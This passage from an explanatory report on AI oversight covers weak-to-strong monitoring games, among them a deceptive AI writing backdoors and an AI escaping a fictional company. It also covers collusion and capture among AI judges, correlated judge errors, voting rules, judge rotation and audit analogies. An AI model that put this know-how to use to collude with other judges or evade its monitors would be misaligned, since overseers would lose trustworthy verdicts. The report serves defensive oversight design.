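The table shows how often Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed if Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

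| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that Houdini has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The other three games have no such baseline. The estimates assume that the overseers use the best number of intermediate steps, and they come from trend lines fitted to the results of single games.

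The value of a stronger judge varied between games. In most versions of Debate and in Wargames, extra capability helped the Guard but gained Houdini little. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding the working backdoors.

Engels and colleagues then modelled chains in which a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the Guard for the next step. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Adding steps makes each one smaller and easier, unlike in the calculation that fixed each step's probability of success at 0.95.

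Suppose the final model is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game, whether it plays as Guard or Houdini. Suppose also that a Guard is rated 600 points higher than a Houdini of equal general ability. If the 1,000-point gap is divided into n equal steps, Houdini's lead in each game is 1,000/n − 600 points.

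| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Adding intermediate judges helps a great deal up to a point, after which the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps in ability between steps. If Guards had no advantage over an equally able Houdini, a single step would work best, but it would succeed only 0.3% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that chains of judges don't help when Houdini has the advantage at equal ability. Before relying on bootstrapping, a developer should therefore check that judging is easier than cheating when both models are equally capable.

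These games are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. It assumes that defeating a stronger model is enough to make it a trustworthy Guard, but a model that loses one game hasn't necessarily become honest.

### Borrowing measures against human collusion

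If developers could make collusion harder, they could use stronger judges with less risk. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how well the methods regulators use against cartels and corrupt officials would work on AI systems.

Separating oversight from operation probably transfers best. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team training a model for performance shouldn't control the thresholds for detecting collusion or the triggers for penalties. This measure applies to people and organisations, so it doesn't depend on an AI system's motives.

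A developer can also use a judge trained differently from the judged model. Idowu and colleagues warn that models built on the same base are more likely to settle on the same strategy without communicating. Restricting communication between the two models is therefore less useful if they are copies, since they may not need to communicate to coordinate. A judge from another company would be harder for the judged model to predict, although leading companies' models share many errors.

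Leniency is harder to apply to AI. In many countries, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment, so each member worries that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The AI equivalent would be to reward a judge for reporting collusion, including its own.

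Copies of one model may have little reason to try to confess first, because staying silent looks safe if each expects the others to make the same choice. A model might also be part of a harmful pattern without having any concept of collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess.

Rewarding a judge for reporting misconduct also encourages false reports. Rosu and Wang's auditor made unfounded accusations when training rewarded it for alarming findings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases involve real misconduct, and a judge reports 9 of them along with 5% of the 990 honest cases. Only 9 of its about 59 reports would be true, and investigators would have to check them all. A human whistleblower can often supply emails or other documents, but an AI judge may offer only its own summary, which investigators would struggle to verify.

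Sanctions can work on AI systems when the offence is easy to measure. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high. Penalising any program whose price was above the market average almost eliminated the collusion. A false pass is much harder to detect than a high price, because someone has to know the correct verdict. Penalising only the false passes that people discover could also teach a judge to collude more carefully.

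A developer could also whitewash a sanctioned model by changing it slightly and releasing it as a new version with a clean record. Removing a colluding judge still protects the cases it would have handled, even if the threat of removal doesn't deter it. Fining the developer might deter collusion better, since a company has money and a lasting legal identity, but Idowu and colleagues caution that fines could punish a company for behaviour it never programmed.

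## Combining several judges and the problem of shared errors

A designer who worries that someone might capture Judge A could have A, B and C all rule on every case and follow the majority. They then form a panel, a group of judges whose verdicts on the same case feed into a fixed rule. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 57.6% of cases and exactly two are right in another 35.2%, so the majority is right in 92.8%, compared with 90% for A alone.

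The panel helps far more if someone captures A. On the cases the captor cares about, A alone would get none right, while the panel is right when B and C are both right, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

Extra judges can also make a panel less accurate. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) showed that adding two judges helps if their optimal weights together exceed that of any existing member. B and C meet this condition, because their log-odds weights add up to 2.8 and A's is 2.2. If B and C were each right only 70% of the time, their weights would add up to 1.7, and the majority would be right in 86.8% of cases, fewer than A alone. The majority would still be right in 49% of the targeted cases, so a designer who feared capture might accept the lower overall accuracy.

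### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for panels comes from a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, about majority votes between two options, one of them correct. If voters err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time.

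Votes aren't necessarily independent just because the voters don't influence one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a convincing witness lied, many of them will be wrong together. AI judges may never see each other's verdicts, but they have learned from much of the same text and often receive the same instructions.

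The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. If some cases are so misleading that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine will be right only about 27% of the time, even if their errors are independent. A panel that does well overall can therefore do worse than one of its members on the hardest cases.

### The effective number of votes

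One way to measure the damage from shared errors is to ask how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. When k judges have an average correlation of r, chance makes their average error rate vary 1 + (k − 1)r times as much as it would if they were independent. Dividing k by that factor gives the effective number of votes:

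effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had about 2.2 effective votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.391).

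Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error patterns as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items but erred independently, to find out how well the judges would have done if they had not shared errors.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
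|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the independent one. It did about as well as its best member on the first dataset and clearly worse on the other two. Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. When all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

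Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole problem, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since a designer would need correct answers to know in advance which judge was best.

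More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on the first dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%, and the Dawid-Skene method lowered it to 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step worsened the correlation, raising it to 0.456. Kohli also found that, for six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have improved the majority's accuracy.

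Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a comparison of two AI systems look more conclusive than it is. If ten judges compare the systems' answers to 100 questions, an evaluator might treat the result as 1,000 separate observations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that in up to 28% of its samples, a test that counted every vote separately found a statistically significant difference when a test that treated each question as one observation did not.

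### Why judges share errors

Using many copies of one model is the least effective way to build a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of a single Qwen3 model. Three judges with a correlation of 0.95 have 1.03 effective votes, so the second and third copies add almost nothing. Errors within panels of MiniMax models were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but still far from independent.

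Different companies' models share many errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Chance agreement would be a third, because each question had three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Even after the researchers allowed for this, more accurate models shared more errors, as Goel and colleagues also found.

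One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. A designer who picks judges from different companies could therefore end up with near-duplicates without knowing it.

Newer models still share errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A high correlation matters less when judges make few errors, and their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time.

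Adding weaker judges can make a panel's votes more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate than both of these panels, although it had the fewest effective votes. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three-model panel.

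In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of task that Kohli used. The judges had only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes, so going from nine judges to 32 gained nothing. Li, Yu and Li did improve smaller panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing up to two redundant ones with judges ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were more diverse and slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the replacements were weaker judges.

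### When a panel beats its best member

Early work on AI panels was more encouraging. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards its members' own answers. These findings are consistent with Kohli's results, because a panel can beat one large model and still do worse than its own best member.

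In *SynthAVE*, a study at Amazon by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), the panel's majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. The panel had 21 judges, made from seven models with three different prompts each, and they decided whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The majority did better even though the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes about 2.6 effective votes, not many more than Kohli's panel had.

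The task probably explains part of the difference. Whether a description mentions a silver finish is usually clearer than whether one sentence implies another, so fewer cases misled several judges at once. Using different model families also helped. Three judges from different families, all given the same prompt, averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model given three different prompts. But this doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, since both used seven families.

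Another part of the difference comes from how Scarinci and colleagues decided which answers were correct. The program that generated the products also labelled each one. When the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted the label without a human check. They therefore counted the panel as correct on all of those products and any dissenting judge as wrong. An expert later checked 400 of these products and rejected the majority's verdict on 12.

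That audit can be used to estimate how much the method overstated the panel's accuracy. Allowing for the mix of unanimous and divided verdicts, about 2.1% of all products had a wrong label that the panel endorsed. Counting these as errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. If the best judge was right about half of these products and repeated the panel's error on the rest, its accuracy would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink from about three points to one. The best judge would have to be right about nearly three quarters of them to match the panel, so the panel was probably better, but by less than the published figures suggest.

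The two studies also show that the effective number of votes doesn't predict whether a panel will beat its best member. That depends on which judges share errors as well as how often they do. On a panel of five, three judges can outvote two that share a blind spot, but if three share it, they form the majority. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one group of judges with similar errors would have corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majority verdicts by their ten small judges.

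Other evidence is just as mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so counting votes couldn't identify the right one. But *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that averaging three different models reduced bias by 37% when judging sentiment and 35% when judging toxicity, compared with a typical single judge. Averaging helps most when the judges' biases differ and partly cancel out.

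### Choosing a decision rule

A panel needs a rule for combining its members' verdicts, and that rule determines which mistakes the panel makes. The table again uses Judges A, B and C, who must approve or refuse each case. It assumes that their errors are independent and that each judge is equally accurate on good and bad cases. The last two columns show what happens when a captor makes A approve a bad case or refuse a good one.

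| Rule | Bad cases approved | Good cases refused | Bad cases approved when A is captured | Good cases refused when A is captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides alone | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 7.2% | 7.2% | 36% | 36% |
| Approval must be unanimous | 0.4% | 42.4% | 4% | 100% |

Requiring all three judges to approve a case protects well against one who has been bribed to approve something dangerous, because the other two would also have to approve it by mistake. But the panel refuses many good cases, and someone who wants to block a rival's product needs to capture only one judge. The rule suits decisions where a false approval could be disastrous and someone outside the panel can review the refusals.

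*Vibe Coding on Trial* tested unanimity on real AI judges. The researchers formed all 63 possible panels from six open models and had them review 492 AI-written database queries. The researchers ran the queries on ten databases to determine which were correct. Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

The best panels of two or three still approved nearly all the correct queries, and slightly under 60% of the wrong ones. If three judges each approved 60% of wrong queries and their errors were independent, all three would approve only 22%, so the modest improvement suggests that the models tended to miss the same errors. Panels of four or five approved few wrong queries but also refused more correct ones. The researchers didn't test majority voting, so their results don't show whether it works better than requiring every judge to approve.

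A panel can also require more than a majority but less than unanimity to accept an output. Because AI judges tend to be too agreeable, *Beyond Consensus* (2025) let any four members of a 14-member panel reject an output. This rule worked better than a simple majority and had the lowest maximum error of the methods tested, at 2.8%.

Suppose a panel has k judges and v votes are enough to refuse a case. If the honest judges rule correctly, a captor must control v judges to block a good case and k − v + 1 to force approval of a bad one. With 14 judges and a threshold of four, those numbers are four and eleven. Lowering v makes false approvals harder to force but false refusals easier.

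Scores need different rules from votes. Averaging is the obvious one, and it works best if the judges' errors are small and random. But one captured judge among five can move the average by up to two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) point out in *RoPoLL* that ordinary faults can have the same effect. In their tests, software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a judge's output, which happened with up to 33% of one small model's scores on multilingual questions.

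The median, or middle score, is harder to manipulate than the average. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses the median of five AI judges to rate the harmfulness of medical answers. If four judges give a harm score of about 0.1 and one gives 0.6, the average rises to nearly 0.2, while the median stays at about 0.1.

Two captured judges out of five can't push the median outside the range of the honest judges' scores, but they can push it to either end of that range, so *No-Harm-Jury* goes too far in saying that two bad judges can't affect the result. If the three honest judges give 2, 3 and 6 on a ten-point scale and both captured judges give 10, the median is 6, although the honest judges' own median is 3. When each judge gives several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity, Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges'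 scores. It also fails once half the judges are bad. The DGrid simulations had already shown how badly a median does when most of the judges it uses dishonestly shift their scores in the same direction.

Weighting judges by accuracy can bring back the single point of failure. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example in which three judges are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. The weights that maximise accuracy give the best judge more influence than the other four combined, so that judge decides every case. The panel is then right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under a simple majority.

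If someone captures the best judge, the weighted panel gets every targeted case wrong, while the simple majority still gets 52% right. If one case in a hundred is targeted, the simple majority is the better choice when a mistake on a targeted case does at least 16 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one. A difference that large is easy to imagine if the targeted case is the release of a dangerous model and the ordinary cases are routine tests.

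A compromise is to make the weights less unequal. Abramowitz and colleagues calculated the weights that an imperfect assessor might give the five judges. The best judge's weight fell just short of a majority, and accuracy dropped only from 90% to 89.8%. The other four could then overrule the best judge, if it were captured, when they all agreed, which would prevent a wrong decision in about 15% of the targeted cases. Selecting judges separately for each case, as Jury-on-Demand does, raises the same problem if the system gives one judge most of the weight.

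### Protection against capture and against shared flaws

A panel that adds little to average accuracy can still be worth having. Suppose B and C are so similar that they always give the same verdict. They then outvote A whenever they disagree with it, so the panel is right in 80% of cases, well below A's 90%. But if someone captures A and makes it give the wrong verdict in targeted cases, the panel is right only when B and C are both right. That happens in 80% of the targeted cases if B and C always agree, compared with 64% if they err independently.

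A panel's resistance to capture therefore depends on how many separate people or systems a captor would have to corrupt, and the effective number of votes is a poor guide to that. Judges from two companies may make many of the same mistakes, but a captor would still need two separate bribes. Three quite different models give little protection if one employee can edit the instructions for all of them, or if one company hosts them and is paid for the evaluation. If B and C had been copies of one model on one server, anyone who broke into that server would have controlled the majority.

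A panel gives no protection against a flaw that all its members share. If A, B and C all mistake a certain kind of insecure code for good defensive programming, they will approve it unanimously, and their agreement will make the verdict look more reliable. Training on the panel's verdicts would reward that code, just as training on a single judge's verdicts would. A panel does better against a bias that only one judge has. If A overrates a habit by half a point and the others don't, averaging the three scores reduces the error to about 0.17 points, though training could still amplify what remains.

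Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a panel against about a hundred cases with trusted answers, to detect shared mistakes and help show which voting rule works best. Kohli found that the estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 cases. A random sample of 100 can easily miss a rare flaw. If all the judges fail on one kind of case that makes up 1% of the total, the sample has a 37% chance of including none.

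A judge that works differently may add more than another language model. Kohli estimated that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the tasks where nine AI judges provided 2.2 to 2.5. When the answer is code, a program that runs it can catch an error that every model overlooks. People have shared weaknesses too, such as a preference for confident answers, so a mixed panel could still unanimously accept a confident answer that contains a subtle mistake.

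## Rotating judges and assigning them by lot

A panel reduces reliance on any one judge but needs several verdicts on every case. Using a single judge for each case, and changing which judge it is between cases, also reduces that reliance but needs only one verdict per case. People often call any such scheme rotation, but there are three different kinds.

On a fixed schedule, each judge serves a set term and then another takes over. This limits how long a careless or captured judge can do damage, and the successor may find the predecessor's mistakes. But everyone knows in advance who will judge and when, so anyone who controls a future judge can wait for that judge's term.

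Drawing judges at random for each case makes it hard to know in advance whom to corrupt. It does less to counter judges' own reasons for leniency, especially if the judged party can influence who is in the draw.

When a third party assigns the judge, the developer being judged can't choose one, so a judge can't win more work by being lenient. The developer also can't try several judges and publish only the most favourable verdict. If it could do this with a bad model and Judges A, B and C, at least one of them would approve the model by mistake 42.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a single judge drawn at random by someone else.

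A scheme can have one of these features without the others. A company that has to change its judge every five years may still pick the most lenient replacement. And if each judge named its own successor, as in the series of turns used to interpret EigenBench scores, a captured judge could name another captured judge.

### A random draw among the three judges

If A, B and C are equally likely to get each case, the verdict is right in 83.3% of cases, the average of their accuracies (90%, 80% and 80%). If someone captures A, the verdict on a targeted case is right only when B or C gets the case and judges it correctly, which happens 53.3% of the time.

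| Arrangement | Right on ordinary cases | Right on targeted cases if A is captured | Verdicts needed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | 0% | 1 |
| Random draw | 83.3% | 53.3% | 1 |
| Majority of all three | 92.8% | 64% | 3 |

The majority vote is better on both counts, so the main reason to prefer a draw is that it costs less. On ordinary cases, the draw scores nearly seven points lower than A alone. If A is certainly captured and one case in a hundred is targeted, the draw is still better than A alone when a mistake on a targeted case does at least 12 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one.

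Designers seldom know whether A is captured. If the probability of capture is q, A alone is right on 0.9 × (1 − q) of targeted cases, and a judge drawn by lot is right on 0.833 − 0.3q. The draw is therefore better once q exceeds about 11%. Above that point, B's 80% accuracy also exceeds A's expected accuracy on targeted cases, but a captor who saw B deciding every case would go after B. The draw avoids this problem because it leaves no single judge worth capturing.

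Drawing a new judge for every case also helps. Suppose a model does five bad things and a captured judge A would pass them all. If the designer draws a new judge each time, there is a 98% chance that B or C will catch at least one. If the designer draws one judge for all five, the chance is only 67%, because A gets the whole series a third of the time.

### Keeping the draw secret

Drawing a judge by lot gives little protection if a briber learns the result in time to bribe that judge. Suppose one of three judges is drawn, a false pass is worth $100,000 to a company, each judge would take a bribe of $40,000, and an unbribed judge would always refuse the pass. If the company knows who has the case, it gains $60,000 by bribing that judge. If it doesn't know, it loses money on average whether it pays one judge $40,000 for an expected benefit of about $33,000 or pays all three $120,000 for a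 benefit of $100,000.

The company could get around this by promising each judge $40,000 but paying only the one that gets the case and passes it, so the bribe would cost no more than before. But the company would still have to approach three judges, and if each is 20% likely to report the offer, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. If the judge's identity stayed secret even after the verdict, such promises would be harder to keep because the company wouldn't know whom to pay.

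Resubmission is another loophole. A company that has captured A and can withdraw whenever the case goes to another judge has an 87% chance of reaching A within five draws. The first draw should therefore be final. For an AI system, the draw should also come after the judged model has answered, so that the model can't tailor its answer to a judge it recognises.

### Rotation rules in financial auditing

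Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest as many judges of AI, since the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. The best-known failure is that of Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited the energy company Enron from Enron's founding in 1985 until its collapse in 2001, and approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

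The length of the relationship was only part of the problem, because a limit on tenure would not have stopped Enron from influencing who judged it. Andersen put a new partner in charge of the Enron audit in 1997, and the misleading accounts continued. In 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters. Bass was an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

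The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals, requires the lead audit partner and the reviewing partner to step down from a company's audit after five years. The company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had testified in favour of making companies change firms (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reported in September that the SEC planned to ease some of the audit rules adopted after Enron.

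The European Union limits the tenure of audit firms as well as partners. Article 17 of its 2014 audit regulation, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, applies to "public-interest entities", such as listed companies and banks. They must change audit firms after ten years, and the old firm can't return for four. Countries may set a shorter limit, or extend it to 20 years if the company invites public bids, or to 24 if it hires more than one firm to audit it jointly. Key partners must leave the audit after seven years. By 2017, most member states had chosen to allow firms 20 years, according to Mazars' *Europe's new experiment* (2017), while Italy and Portugal allowed nine and Bulgaria seven.

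The regulation also covers a form of whitewashing. An audit firm's years with a client include those of any firm it has acquired or merged with, so a merger doesn't reset the count. A similar rule for AI judges would count a new version of a model as the same judge.

South Korea goes further and periodically takes the choice away from the company. Under a 2017 law, passed after an accounting scandal at the shipbuilder Daewoo, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. The regulator matches companies and audit firms largely by size, not by lot. The company still pays the fee, but for those three years it can't dismiss an auditor for being strict.

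### Evidence from Italy and China

Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, which makes it one of the best places to study the effects. The evidence there is mostly discouraging. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors spent 17% more hours than normal on the first year's audit but charged 16% less. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Outgoing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their final year, with no drop in effort. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's tenure. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* describes another Italian study, in which the stock market regulator was most likely to caution audit firms in their first year with a client.

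Another study of Italy suggests that the explanation may be auditors' incentives, rather than the time they need to learn about a company and the knowledge lost at each rotation. Auditors there served three-year terms and could stay for at most three. *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors became more cautious in the last term, judging by measures such as how promptly the accounts recognised losses. Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* attributes this to incentives. In the first two terms the auditor wants the client to reappoint it, but in the third it has to leave anyway, so it has less reason to please the client.

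Both explanations predict better audits towards the end of an auditor's tenure. If auditors improve by learning, a time limit removes them just as they become most useful, but if they improve because they can't be reappointed, the limit causes the improvement. Learning should improve audits gradually, while losing the chance of reappointment should improve them suddenly in the final term. The two are hard to tell apart because they can occur together and every company in these studies was subject to the same rule. A single long term with no renewal would suit both explanations, since the judge would have time to learn and no reappointment to seek.

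Since 2003, Chinese rules have required audit partners to step down after five years. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang measured quality by the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts before publication. This is more direct than inferring quality from the published accounts, as most studies have to do. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The new partner may bring a fresh view, and the departing one may be more careful because a colleague is about to see the work. The second effect occurs only if the departing partner knows that a successor is coming, so an announced schedule has some value that a surprise replacement lacks.

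CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* describes a study of 4,257 changes of audit partner in China between 2003 and 2015, which compared the chosen successors with about 53,000 other possible pairings. Audit firms preferred successors who had worked with the departing partner. The researchers found no sign that this reduced quality, although a successor close to the predecessor might be expected to overlook more. These successors were also more likely to issue opinions warning of problems in the accounts. However, firms chose connected successors more often for companies with complex accounts, so the connection may not have caused the extra warnings.

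Changing the firm seems to cost more than changing the partner, probably because a new partner can still draw on colleagues who know the client. In both cases the client still chooses and pays the firm, and the best evidence on the effects of that arrangement comes from pollution audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must pay for an annual emissions audit, and the auditors send their readings to the state regulator. The rules already required rotation, with audit firms limited to three years in a row at the same plant, but the system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

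Rotation failed to prevent this because the plant also chose the next auditor. An auditor known for leniency could lose one client after three years and easily find others.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
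- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate of these "back-checks", but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

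To compare the two systems, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings actually just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

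Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Plants knew when auditors were coming and could have run cleaner that day, which might explain part of the gap, but that wouldn't easily explain why so many reported readings fell just under the limit. The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparisons within firms showed a similar improvement, so the new rules didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for designers because they can change a judge's incentives more easily than its character.

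Plants also polluted less under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator treated violations. More honest audits changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of its actions against readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against readings up to one and a half times the limit.

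The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The timing of the accuracy bonus provides some weaker evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But all the auditors under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so some other change at that time might explain the jump.

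The parts probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. Without random assignment, leniency would still attract clients, and bribes would be easier to arrange. Without an adequate fee, an honest auditor would lose money. A designer who copied only the random draw therefore shouldn't expect an 80% reduction in false verdicts. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

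### What carries over to AI judges

The evidence from auditing applies most directly to people and organisations that want more work. An AI judge doesn't normally seek reappointment, although the company that sells it may. If customers can choose among AI judges, a company could profit from making its judge lenient, just as Gujarat's auditors profited from being lenient. Having a third party assign the judge would help reduce that incentive.

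A model trained on an AI judge's verdicts adapts to the judge's errors, even though a judge with fixed weights and instructions doesn't become friendlier with a client over the years. Rotating judges can slow or stop this adaptation, but only if the other judges don't share the errors.

The earlier example of a fault that spreads in training illustrates this. Answers with the fault are 0.3 points worse than the rest, but a biased judge scores them 0.2 points higher. Suppose that A, B and C take turns judging and that the fault spreads in proportion to the average difference in scores.

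| Judges with the bias | Average score of faulty answers, compared with the rest | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.13 lower | The fault becomes rarer |
| A and B | 0.03 higher | The fault spreads a sixth as fast as with A alone |
| All three | 0.20 higher | Rotation makes no difference |

If A were the only judge, the fault would spread from 2% of answers to half of them in about 80 batches. With rotation, this would take about 480 batches if B shares A's bias, so rotation would delay the spread but not prevent it. If only A has the bias, the other two judges penalise the fault enough to make it decline.

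Replacing a judge with another model from the same family is therefore a poor form of rotation. It resembles replacing an audit partner with a close colleague, but the reassuring result from China may not apply to models. Colleagues can share knowledge of a client and still reach their own conclusions, whereas models built on the same base may have the same blind spot. Even judges from different companies share many errors. Changing judges frequently also makes training more varied, which might teach the model being trained a general habit of seeking reward rather than the quirks of any one judge.

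Reinforcement learning often subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same question from each answer's score. This cancels out a judge's general leniency only if one judge scores the whole group, so designers should draw a new judge for each question, not for each answer.

### How scores change with the judge

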